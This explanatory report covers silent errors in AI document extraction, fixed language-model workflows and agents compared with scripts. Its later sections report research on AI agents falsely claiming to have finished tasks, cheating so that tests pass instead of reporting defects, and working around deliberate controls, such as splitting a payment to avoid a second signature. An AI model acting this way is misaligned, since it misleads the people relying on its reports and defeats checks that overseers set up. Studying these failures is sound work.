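Software produced clean, plausible, wrong digits long before anyone used language models to read documents. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine. In the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room beside it as 14 (Kriesel, 2013, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*). In a scanned cost table, a 65 had become an 85. Someone noticed only because the numbers in such tables usually rise from row to row.

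Compression caused the errors. OCR was switched off, so the scanner was not recognizing text. To make files smaller, it cut the page into small image patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one patch per group, which it used in place of every patch in that group. If a 6 was grouped with 8s, the scan showed a sharp 8 in its place. The image format, JBIG2, also allows a method that prevents such errors by storing the differences between each original patch and the shared one.

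Xerox already knew that its strongest compression setting, called "normal", could substitute characters. It had put notices in the machine's administration panel and in a manual of about 300 pages, but the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem. Xerox then assured customers that the factory settings were safe. Kriesel reproduced the error with those settings too, and The Register (2013) reported that Xerox had admitted a software bug left some risk even at the highest quality.

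Xerox (2013) said that substitution was unlikely in normal office documents and affected "stress documents", with small or hard-to-read type, stray pixels or signs of repeated scanning. Kriesel replied that the machines had also changed characters that were small but perfectly readable. The bug was eight years old and, according to reseller data he cites, hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use. Xerox released the first patches on 22 August and the last in October. Nobody knows how many scans contain wrong numbers, and the patches can't restore the original digits in old files.

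A template and a language model would both read the 85 correctly and return the wrong price. The digits would be sharp, so the image quality would not reveal the error. Scanning the page twice would not reliably reveal it either, because although one of Kriesel's machines made different errors on each run, another made the same ones every time.

### Checks and their limits

Arithmetic checks can expose a wrong amount regardless of what caused the error, including a scanner, but they can't test a due date or a supplier's name. Some identifiers have check digits that help detect misreadings. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two, chosen so that the whole number, after a fixed rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Any single misread digit changes the remainder, but a valid IBAN belonging to the wrong company still passes. Jin and colleagues found that rules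 of this kind added little in their tests, because the wrong values were well formed and the documents contained no identifiers with check digits.

Matching against a purchase order would catch the €190 total. But with a 2 percent tolerance, the check would accept €1,198 in place of €1,190. It might also accept the new supplier's €1,000, since many orders list prices before tax. Electricity bills usually have no purchase order to match against.

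#### Linking a value to its place on the page

Extraction software can return the page and position of each value, so that a program or a reviewer can look for it there. This check can expose an invented due date, but a date taken from a neighbouring field will still be found at the position given. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Gemini gave the issue date of a broadcast confirmation as 6 August 2020, with a stated confidence of 99.5 percent. That was the printing date, which appeared in the footer, and the issue date was 21 July.

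Jin and colleagues caught this error by comparing the value's position with the usual position of issue dates in similar documents. Their program gave the answer an 8.3 percent chance of being correct. Like a template, this method relies on expected positions, but it uses them to judge whether a value is doubtful instead of to decide where to read it. It also shares a template's weakness, because a layout unlike any earlier one gives the program little to compare. Values from such layouts should mostly go to a person.

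The exact position of an extracted value on the page is still hard to obtain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best system scored 84.9 percent for giving a correct value with the right page, but only 46.4 percent for giving a correct value with the right position on that page. The general-purpose models and coding agents returned no positions by default.

#### Agreement between two readings

Asking the same model several times reveals errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that the model makes every time. Jin and colleagues found that many extraction errors were the same every time.

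Kumar instead had GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once by asking for each field in turn and once by asking for a list of the values it found. The model tends to invent values for missing fields under the first method and to miss less prominent values under the second, so a due date that appears only in the first answer is suspect. Kumar combined these comparisons with signals such as image sharpness. The combined score ranked a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 74.4 percent for asking the same question five times and 50 percent for chance.

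Two different models can also check each other. On real invoices, adding a second model raised Jin and colleagues' automatic approval rate from roughly 40 percent to 49.4 percent at the 10 percent error limit. But different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. The two models chose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict, and more accurate models did so more often.

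In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Reading an invoice is a different task, but a net amount labelled "Total" could also mislead several models at once. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark could contain such shared errors, because for real documents they treated a value as correct if all their extraction systems agreed on it.

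A template and a language model should be a better pair, since they fail for different reasons. In the example with the moved total, the template returns €190 and the language model returns €1,190. However, somebody has to maintain the templates.

#### Confidence thresholds

A system can accept only values whose confidence score is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. In Kumar's test, 99.1 percent of the values in the highest-scoring group were correct, but the whole test set had only 267 values. The developer has to set the threshold using documents with known answers, which is easy to do badly. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports tests of a faulty procedure that was meant to limit errors to 10 percent of accepted values. The actual error rate was 12.7 percent, because the data reserved for setting the threshold had also influenced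 the confidence score.

Values from one document also tend to fail together, for instance when the whole page is blurred. The same work estimates that 1,000 values carry only as much information as about 400 to 540 independent ones, so a developer who treats the values as independent will be too sure of the error rate.

#### Permission to answer "not present"

The simplest defence against invented values is a schema that lets the model leave a field empty. Zhang and colleagues still found invented values when blanks were allowed, so this option is not enough by itself. A model can also leave too many fields empty. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian prescriptions, counts a blank as a miss if a person could have read the field. It reports clear, hard-to-read and absent fields separately, so that a model can't earn a good score by leaving every difficult field empty.

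A schema should also distinguish "not on the page" from "on the page but unreadable", because a clerk has to handle the two cases differently. If the supplier gave no due date, the clerk can apply the payment terms in the contract. If a stamp covers the date, those terms might give a different date from the one printed, so the clerk has to find a cleaner copy or ask.

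## Which weaknesses does a fixed language-model workflow keep?

A language model that extracts values from invoices can cope with unfamiliar wording or a new layout. But extraction is usually one step in a longer process, and in a fixed workflow people still define the order of the steps, the branches between them and the format of each step's output.

*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), which discusses systems that answer questions from tables, explains that a workflow's fixed order gives each step a well-defined input, because the developer knows which steps came before it. But the paper adds that a fixed order can't adapt to an unusual request, surprising data, or an error for which nobody wrote a recovery path. For example, a workflow that fetches all its tables before analysing them can't fetch another if the analysis turns out to need one.

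### A support email that fits no category

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances answers emails with this workflow:

1. Code collects a new email.
2. A model labels it "refund", "delivery" or "faulty product".
3. Code starts the branch for that label. In the delivery branch, a model writes three lines: the order number, the problem (late, lost, damaged or wrong address) and a one-sentence summary.
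4. Code reads the three lines, looks up the order, sends the standard reply for that problem and closes the case.

A stranger writes that he is not a customer but keeps receiving order confirmations for a Ms Keller that show her home address and phone number. He includes the latest one. Somebody should correct her account and tell her that the shop has been sending her personal data to the wrong person, but none of the labels covers this problem.

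| What the developer wrote | What happens to this email |
|---|---|
| Three labels | The model has to choose one, and picks "delivery" because the email mentions orders and an address |
| No step for privacy problems | The delivery branch runs, and nobody responsible for customer data hears of the email |
| A required field with four possible problems | The model picks "wrong address", the nearest of the four |
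| A parser that takes the first line as the order number | The code finds Ms Keller's order, which is a valid one |
| A standard reply for "wrong address" | The stranger receives a link for changing the delivery address on Ms Keller's order |

The case closes without an error and raises the shop's straight-through processing rate.

The model may have understood the email. If someone had asked what it was about, the model would probably have answered that the shop was exposing a customer's data. Unlike MYCIN, which lacked the knowledge to treat cholera properly, the shop's model has the relevant knowledge, but the workflow gives the model no way to use it.

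If the stranger had not included the confirmation, the model would have had no order number to extract. If it had then left out the first line, the parser would have taken "wrong address" as the order number. The look-up would have failed with an error, luckily for Ms Keller.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how the same type of parser failed silently in Wu's personal assistant system. The code expected a set number of lines for each item, but the model occasionally omitted one. Every later field then moved up a place, so users received messages with a separator where the title should have been. Wu now requires parsers to find each value by name instead of position.

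### Adding an "other" branch

The shop's developer can add a fourth label, "other", and have the code put those emails in an exception queue. The list of delivery problems also needs a "none of these" option, in case an email that doesn't fit gets past the first step. The stranger's message can then reach a person. The developer only has to foresee that some emails won't fit the categories, not that one will raise a privacy problem.

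Developers don't always get such a branch by default. n8n, a platform for building automations from ready-made steps, has a step that uses a language model to sort text into categories. According to n8n's *Text Classifier*, the documentation for this step, it discards any item that fits no category unless the developer turns on an extra branch called "Other". With the default setting, the stranger's email could disappear from the workflow.

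An "other" branch works only if the model uses it. Researchers often test this with CLINC150, a collection of short requests on subjects such as banking and travel, including some that fit none of its categories. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that Claude recognised 85.6 percent of these out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1 percent for RoBERTa, an older language model trained on the categories. This advantage over earlier classifiers supports using a language model for the sorting step.

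In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier with an "Out of scope" category assigned 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests and 96 of 4,500 ordinary ones to that category. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and 20 fit no category. At those rates, about 18 of the 20 would go to the queue, together with about 21 ordinary emails, and the workflow would assign the other two to categories they don't fit. Someone would have to read 39 emails a day instead of 1,000. The shop's results could be better or worse, because customers' emails are longer than these requests and some of the test's labels are doubtful.

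The developer could instead set aside any email to which the model gives a low confidence score. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a few examples of each of eight categories and had it label 1,000 IT support tickets. It labelled 45.9 percent correctly but gave every answer the maximum confidence score, so no threshold could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Gupta used small or old models and gave them no definitions of the categories, which helps explain the low accuracy. But n8n also warns that its confidence scores are the model's own estimates and can change between runs.

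### Fields that the model has to fill

The "none of these" option matters because software can force a model's answer into a given form. An OpenAI feature guarantees that an answer matches the developer's schema, so the model can't return a value outside the list of allowed values. *Structured Outputs*, the feature's guide, warns that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. Every field must be required, but a developer can allow "null" as a value and tell the model when to use it.

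*PhantomFill* tested this with 20 support tickets that listed details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but stated that the customer's call had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it could answer in ordinary sentences or when the form allowed "insufficient evidence". When the form required a choice from a list of sentiments, it chose one for every ticket, for instance labelling a customer "frustrated" because the priority was high. In the same forms, it wrote "no quote available" in the free-text field for the customer's words.

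Three Claude models invented nothing in any of these conditions. When the fields were required, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 explained the problem in prose, which would cause an error in most parsers. Opus 4.8 returned a short record in its own format with the status "insufficient_data". These failures are visible unless the workflow skips whatever it can't parse. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly.

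In another part of the test, models had to describe the replies to a social media post without seeing them. Nine smaller open models invented an answer in 60 to 100 percent of cases, even when the form allowed "insufficient evidence". A developer who chooses a small, cheap model for the sorting step therefore has to test whether it ever uses the "other" label.

These experiments each test a single step. No published test appears to have sent out-of-scope messages through a complete fixed workflow and counted how many ended in a wrong action without an alert. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, come closest to testing the harm from a fixed order. They ran a model-written program partway through a task, then either left it unchanged or let another model replace the remaining steps. The unchanged programs completed 13 of 20 file-handling tasks. Replacement by a model that reasoned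 at length raised this to 15 or 16, but replacement by a faster model resulted in only 10 to 13. The unchanged programs completed all 134 simulated household tasks, and replacement lowered this to 127. Keeping the original steps therefore helped on some tasks and hurt on others, though Ning, Li and colleagues did not choose the tasks for being out of scope.

### What 6,003 published workflows contain

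Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. Their program read each workflow's file and traced where the model's output could go, including to external actions such as sending an email, posting a message or writing to a database.

| How model output reaches an external action | Workflows | Share |
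|---|---|---|
| Through other workflow logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| With no detected check | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| After human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

The share of workflows with no detected check may understate how many paths are unguarded. One path with a condition or an approval step was enough to move a whole workflow into a safer category, even if its other paths had neither. A condition also counted as logic when it only decided whether to send a message by email or chat. However, many unguarded actions are probably harmless, such as posting a summary in the author's own chat channel.

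Only 1,829 of the workflows had any error handling, and Tang and colleagues could trace that handling to a model's output in 684 of them. Most of the handling was settings on individual steps, such as retrying, continuing after an error, or producing output even when there was no data. Of the 5,383 error-handling mechanisms, 111 stopped the workflow with an error and 100 started a separate error procedure. Continuing after an error can hide it, as in the invoice program that skipped rows. None of these settings would react to the stranger's email, because a step that returns the wrong label has run without an error.

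These workflows are published templates, many probably examples or demonstrations, and a company that copies one may add its own approval step. Tang and colleagues read the files without running them, so their figures describe how people design workflows, not how often the workflows fail. Not all of the workflows are strictly fixed, since the model's main task in 999 of them was planning or acting as an agent.

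#### An invoice workflow with several checks

One of the templates is more careful than most. A user uploads an invoice to the chat service Slack, software converts it to text, and a Claude model extracts fields such as the supplier and the amount due. The workflow then applies these checks:

1. Code removes stray formatting from the model's answer, confirms that it can read the rest as structured data, and puts the numbers in a standard form.
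2. It looks for duplicates within the batch.
3. It compares the invoice with the records in a database and decides what to do next.
4. If the case is ambiguous, it sends a message to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

Tang and colleagues point out that these checks mostly detect malformed, duplicate or ambiguous answers, and do not fully compare the values with the original invoice. A misread amount on a new invoice would probably pass every check and never reach the person in the last step, because it would not look ambiguous.

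The correct format is weak evidence that an answer's content is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models whose answers matched the required schema more than 97 percent of the time still got 17 to 31 percent of individual values wrong. A workflow that checks only the schema would have accepted nearly all of those wrong values.

### Errors that come out as normal text

Wu's assistant system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which collect information, pass it to language models and send the results to a person through a messaging service. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

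The most striking incident began in a nightly job that looked for connections across about 290 notes:

1. One note contained a character that the code could not encode, so the code sent an incomplete request to a model.
2. The server rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400".
3. A logging function printed its messages to the same channel as the results. The job therefore stored the error messages as if they were findings from the notes.
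4. A later model call received these messages, with instructions to look for connections. It wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the job sent this to the user as a routine digest.

Each part worked as written, and there was no crisis. The most important repair was a few characters of code that sent the log messages to a separate channel.

The Ariane 5 rocket was also lost after one computer read another's diagnostic message as data, but it broke up within seconds. In an older reporting program, the words "HTTP Error 400" would probably have stopped the run or appeared in the digest, where a reader could recognise them as an error. The language model replaced them with a fluent, plausible account, which removed the evidence that anything had gone wrong. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". It can happen without a language model. In one of the four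 incidents Wu puts in this class, an ordinary script produced leftover headings that passed for a weekly review.

The other 18 incidents had more familiar causes. For example, a new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and a summary ignored checks that had crashed and reported that all checks had passed. A fixed workflow with language models can still fail in all the ways other software does.

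#### Who noticed

A person reading the output discovered about 70 percent of these failures, for instance because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and concluded that these checks could not have fully caught any of them, mostly because nobody had anticipated those types of fault. Checks that Wu added afterwards could at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

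This evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the article, classified the incidents themselves. Wu included only failures that had been silent, so the sample omits any that the tests caught at once. It also omits any that nobody has found yet. The 70 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how useful tests are in general, and the incidents can't show what share of all failures are silent.

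*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that 75.17 percent of failures were silent in its tests of systems in which several language models work together. In these silent failures, the answers looked plausible but were unusable. Such systems need not follow a fixed order of steps, so the figure is only a rough guide to fixed workflows.

#### Checking between steps

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured what happens to a wrong number in a fixed workflow with four model calls. The first call extracts figures from a company's financial filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews the report without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first call, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent.

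GPT-4o, prompted to find suspicious claims without seeing the sources, flagged 72.0 percent of the altered figures immediately after the change but 50.9 percent in the final reports. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with the correct ones fell from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. A false cost figure can become a growth rate in the second step and a phrase such as "significant cost headwinds" in the third, which leaves the program no number to compare.

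In a second experiment, the program's checks ran at different points:

| When the program checked the numbers | Altered figures that survived | Reports free of them | Consistency score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last step | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After every step | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checks because the final check could detect an error but had no later step to correct it, whereas a real company could hold the report back. The checks also had the correct figures to compare with, which a workflow has only if it keeps the source data and can find the right number in it. Still, a value is easier to check while it is in its original form. The first check caught 75.4 percent of the altered figures, and all the checks together caught 76.9 percent. In the shop's workflow, an early check could compare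 the sender's address with the one on Ms Keller's account before the code sends anything about her order.

An evaluator that could not see the filings assigned the consistency scores. Reports checked only at the end had the highest average score, although four-fifths of them still contained a false figure. Reports checked after every step scored lowest, largely because the workflow had often removed a false figure without adding the correct one, which left a visible gap.

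## Do agents handle unanticipated inputs better?

Agents handle some unanticipated inputs better than scripts do, particularly screens that have changed. Their advantage is much smaller when a tool returns a wrong number that looks normal. An agent that meets an obstacle may also work around it in a way nobody wanted.

Agents have an advantage because they choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. In the kitchen-appliance shop, an agent that received the stranger's email could open Ms Keller's account, see that it lists the stranger's email address, and ask a colleague who handles privacy complaints. If the account page had moved, the agent could look for it in another menu. A script can take such steps only where its programmer wrote them. But the agent also decides whether to take them, and it could instead send the link for changing the delivery address and close the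 case.

### Agents and scripts on the same tasks

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared UiPath, a widely used RPA product, with an Anthropic agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent used the model Claude Sonnet 4. The three tasks came from a website where RPA developers practise:

| Task | Successful runs, UiPath | Successful runs, agent | Time per run, UiPath / agent | Setup time, UiPath / agent |
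|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy staff records from a spreadsheet into a web form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s / not finished | 40 min / not finished |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s / 110 s | 38 min / 10 min |
| Copy details from four invoices into a file | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s / 203 s | 240 min / 15 min |

The web form rearranges its fields after every round. The agent found the right fields in every round, but its software froze after several actions and lost track of the task, so the researchers ran it only once. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened an office program it did not need, and the run then usually failed. With only ten runs each, the gap between six and ten successes could be due to chance. The 240 minutes include about two hours that the developer spent learning to use text recognition and correcting a formatting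 mistake.

UiPath completed the moving form every time, but the automation's developer knew that the fields would move and could choose selectors that did not depend on their position. A test of unanticipated input would instead change the form after the developer had finished, without telling anyone.

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a script and an agent on work that a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand. She had been downloading her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. The script and the agent each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, and had to download the relevant reports but skip other documents, such as letters about planned operations. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

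| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or not | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, of 142 wanted | 0 | 5 |
| Documents downloaded by mistake, of 314 unwanted | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

All five reports that the agent missed were in the first round. Its recall, the share of wanted reports that it collected, was 92.96 percent in that round and 100 percent a week later. The script's recall was 100 percent both times. The portal's layout had not changed between rounds, and Schulz and colleagues leave the cause of the agent's uneven recall to future work.

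The script's five mistakes were silent. The portal displays each report in a frame, which is a page embedded in another page. The script sometimes chose the largest frame when the report was in a different one, or read a frame that was still loading. A selector that finds a table cell by its position makes the same type of error. The researchers could count the script's mistakes because they had a list of the reports each patient should have, which a clinic relying on the script would not normally have. They then found the cause in the script's logs and corrected it.

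Because the layout stayed the same, the study could not test whether the agent adapts better. The agent also used ordinary code to filter and download the reports, so the comparison mainly concerns how it navigated the portal.

Both studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which would probably miss fewer reports and finish more of the practice tasks. No published study appears to have compared how a working script and a current agent handle an unannounced change to the interface. The closest evidence comes from tests of agents alone.

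### Changed screens and tools

Software updates provide a realistic test because they aren't designed to confuse agents. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested agents on 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and repeated the tasks on two newer versions of the site. Agents that started fresh did better on the newer versions than on the old one. The researchers suspect that the newer pages are easier for software to navigate and may be more familiar to the models from training.

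The results were different for agents that reused what they had stored while working on the old version:

| Agent system | Success on version 18, starting fresh | Success on version 18, using material from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The stored material included details such as button identifiers, which no longer matched the new pages. An agent that follows its own old notes can therefore become brittle in the same way as a script. SKILL.nb, the researchers' own system, avoided this by keeping a plain-language description of each step to use when its stored code no longer fit the page.

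So an agent adapts because it reads the current page, and it loses some of that ability when it relies on its memory of the previous version to save time. The agents that started fresh coped with the update but were still unreliable, failing at 39 to 51 percent of the tasks.

Sudden disturbances cause agents more trouble than a redesign does. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without 42 types of disturbance. Six used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts. This measure is generous, because a business process often gets only one attempt.

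| Type of disturbance | Example | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Larger text, or a box that covers part of the page | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | A control that responds in an unexpected way | 23.1% |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Temporal | A delay, or an incoming phone call | 35.3% |

Every agent did worse with disturbances. The best one completed 85.6 percent of tasks without them and 71.4 percent with them. Two phone agents using the same model both completed 40.0 percent of the undisturbed tasks, but one dropped to 25.7 percent with disturbances and the other to 8.6 percent, so the software around the model matters a lot. People completed all of a sample of the disturbed tasks within the agents' ten-step limit.

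The disturbances also led agents to take actions that the researchers had listed as unsafe for the task. The share of runs without any such action fell from 98.6 to 78.6 percent for the program that used Claude. A script would usually have stopped when it could not find the button it needed.

Timing is difficult for agents partly because they are slow, so a screen may change between when an agent looks at it and when it clicks. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied this with models small enough to run on a single local machine. In one task, a banner appeared after two seconds and pushed a button aside while the model was still choosing where to click. The click missed in all 100 trials, but it succeeded in all 100 when a short piece of code updated the position just before the click.

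Having the model look again worked only if the screen then stayed still. In another task, the page replaced a security code after two seconds. The agent typed the old code in all 100 trials, but succeeded in 98 when it restarted its decision from a new screenshot. A second look could make matters worse if the target kept moving. At a slow speed, the original click hit every time, but the agent that looked again always missed because the target had moved by the time the agent answered. A faster model would reduce this problem. Most office software doesn't have moving targets, but a list of orders that refreshes every few seconds could have the same effect.

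Agents that call tools directly, rather than through a screen, depend on the tools' names and descriptions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports tests in which developers had renamed a tool's inputs or left outdated examples in its description. Most of the resulting failures were easy to detect, like that of the bot that stops when "Search" becomes "Find". A program that checked each call against the tool's current definition would have caught 20 of 22 failures in one set of tests and all 45 in another.

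An agent that improvises with its tools can produce an error that such a check would accept. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model needed the locations of two places, but the database had neither. Another tool always returned the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, so that developers could test the connection. The model used that distance.

### Success that did not happen

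*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined how often agents wrongly claimed to have finished a task in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents, built on eight families of models, could change records for an airline, a shop or a phone company. A program compared the final records with the correct ones. One agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained neither change.

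| Setting | Conversations | Failures | Failures in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

These percentages are shares of the failures. As a share of all conversations, false claims made up about 10 percent for the airline and the shop together, and 0.4 percent for the phone company. In the phone company's conversations, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have exposed mistakes before the end. Because only this setting gave the customer that ability, Advani warns that other differences between the settings could also explain the gap.

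False claims accounted for 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures but 79 percent of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. That reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. Advani classified the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5 percent of the 200 labels they checked. A fifth of the failures were too ambiguous to classify, so the true share of false claims could be higher.

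Other language models were poor at finding the false claims. Given the conversation, the best of them rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They treated confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program trained to recognize words and phrases that tend to accompany false claims did better. Reviewers who read the 10 percent of conversations it ranked most suspicious would find 72 percent of the false claims, but half of what they read would be false alarms. A company that can check its own database for the refund doesn't need to judge the wording.

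The "Import complete" message from the invoice program that skipped rows was also a false claim of success. But its programmer wrote that message in advance for every run, and anyone who read the code could see that it did not depend on the result. An agent writes a new message each time, with details such as the amount of the refund, so a customer has more reason to believe it.

### Wrong numbers from working tools

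An agent can also finish its task with a wrong result because a tool returned misleading output. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public APIs for research data. Eleven answered at least one of these requests without reporting an error. Many ignored filters with slightly wrong names and returned the count for the whole collection, up to 691 times too large.

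The researchers then built a catalogue of 400 records with similar faults and asked agents how many records met two or three conditions. Seven open models gave a wrong number in 74.0 percent of the runs with a fault. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59.0 to 89.4 percent. Sending each request twice did not help, because the faults produced the same wrong number both times.

An agent could have exposed many of these faults with two extra requests. If N is the number of records that meet a condition, then for any conditions A and B:

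N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue has 120 blood samples, 50 of them from women. An API that ignores the condition about women returns 120 both when the agent asks for blood samples from women and when it asks for blood samples that are not from women. The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240.

Dip and colleagues had the harness that runs the agent's tools make this check. They compared several ways of using the result:

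| What the harness did when the check failed | Wrong answers, seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned the agent, whose instructions allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

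Most of the models that received a warning still reported the number. Many of the open models' wrong answers mentioned the warning, so those models had detected the problem but did not readily withhold an answer. Permission to abstain helped some of them greatly and others hardly at all.

Withholding the number prevented wrong answers but rarely led to correct ones. The open models' rate of correct answers under these faults fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent, and in nearly all other runs they answered that they could not determine the count. The check also does not detect faults that leave the sum unchanged. On six more types of fault, which the researchers wrote after finishing their system, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent.

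A script that used the same faulty API would have recorded the same wrong number, so these results don't favour scripts. They show that agents can investigate but often don't when nothing looks wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites Kraishan's similar finding that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

Agents that write their own database queries can introduce such errors themselves. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions under three sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, 82 to 84 of its queries ran without an error, but only 20 to 24 gave the right answer, so most of the wrong answers would have reached a user without an error message. About half of the right answers came from queries that failed the paper's checks, for example because a query might have used the wrong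 filter and matched the expected result by luck. That share is uncertain, because there were few right answers and some of the rejected queries may have been acceptable alternatives.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't finish a task properly can tell someone, but it may not. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), agents could have reported a defect in the task in any of 1,800 runs by mentioning it in their answer, but they did so in only 213.

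*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes impossible tasks in which an agent could make the software tests pass only by cheating. Giving two models a way to file a complaint made no difference. Neither used it, and both cheated in all 16 of their runs. When the main instructions stated the restriction directly, one model cheated in 3 of 16 runs and the other in none.

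Clearer instructions and a dedicated tool can therefore make a large difference. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair software and introduced faults into the agents' computers. Some faults disappeared if the agent tried again, but others needed a person, for instance because the agent had no permission to change a file. An agent fails on the temporary faults if it always gives up at the first error, and wastes time on the others if it never gives up.

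The study covered eight current models and 19,371 runs. When a fault required outside help, the agent saw enough evidence of this in 98.6 percent of the runs, usually within a few steps. Yet in 34.0 percent of them, it continued until it reached the 80-step limit. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced that share to 6.7 percent. The tool also led a few agents to hand over problems that another attempt would have solved, and one model hardly used it.

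### When the obstacle is deliberate

An agent's persistence can be useful or harmful, depending on why the obstacle is there. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier €12,000 and cannot find the "Pay" button. If a redesign has moved the button into a menu, the company wants the agent to look for it. But the company may have removed the button because payments above €10,000 need a second signature. The agent might then find that it can avoid the second signature by making two payments of €6,000.

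In both cases the agent sees a missing button and finds another route to its goal. The screen may not show why the button is missing, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did not include the reason for the age limit. An experienced clerk would probably know about the second signature, or would suspect something and ask. An agent may know about such controls in general, but it still has to connect that knowledge with this button, and its instructions are to pay the supplier.

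A script would stop with an error in both cases. After a redesign, the stop is a nuisance because the company has to repair the script. When the payment lacks a signature, the stop protects the company, although the script's author may never have thought about signatures. Replacing the script with an agent removes both the nuisance and this accidental protection.

Chen and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to training that rewards models for completing tasks. In their tests, whenever they detected an unsafe request from an agent facing a permanent obstacle, the agent had already seen enough evidence to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) likewise reported that, in most of the cases it covered, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

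A company can make a deliberate obstacle easier to recognise by stating its purpose. A message such as "Payments above €10,000 need a second signature" gives an agent a reason to stop, which a missing button does not. The results with warnings suggest that some models would carry on anyway, so the payment system itself should add up payments to the same supplier and refuse the second €6,000 payment.

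## Does this record count against fixed workflows?

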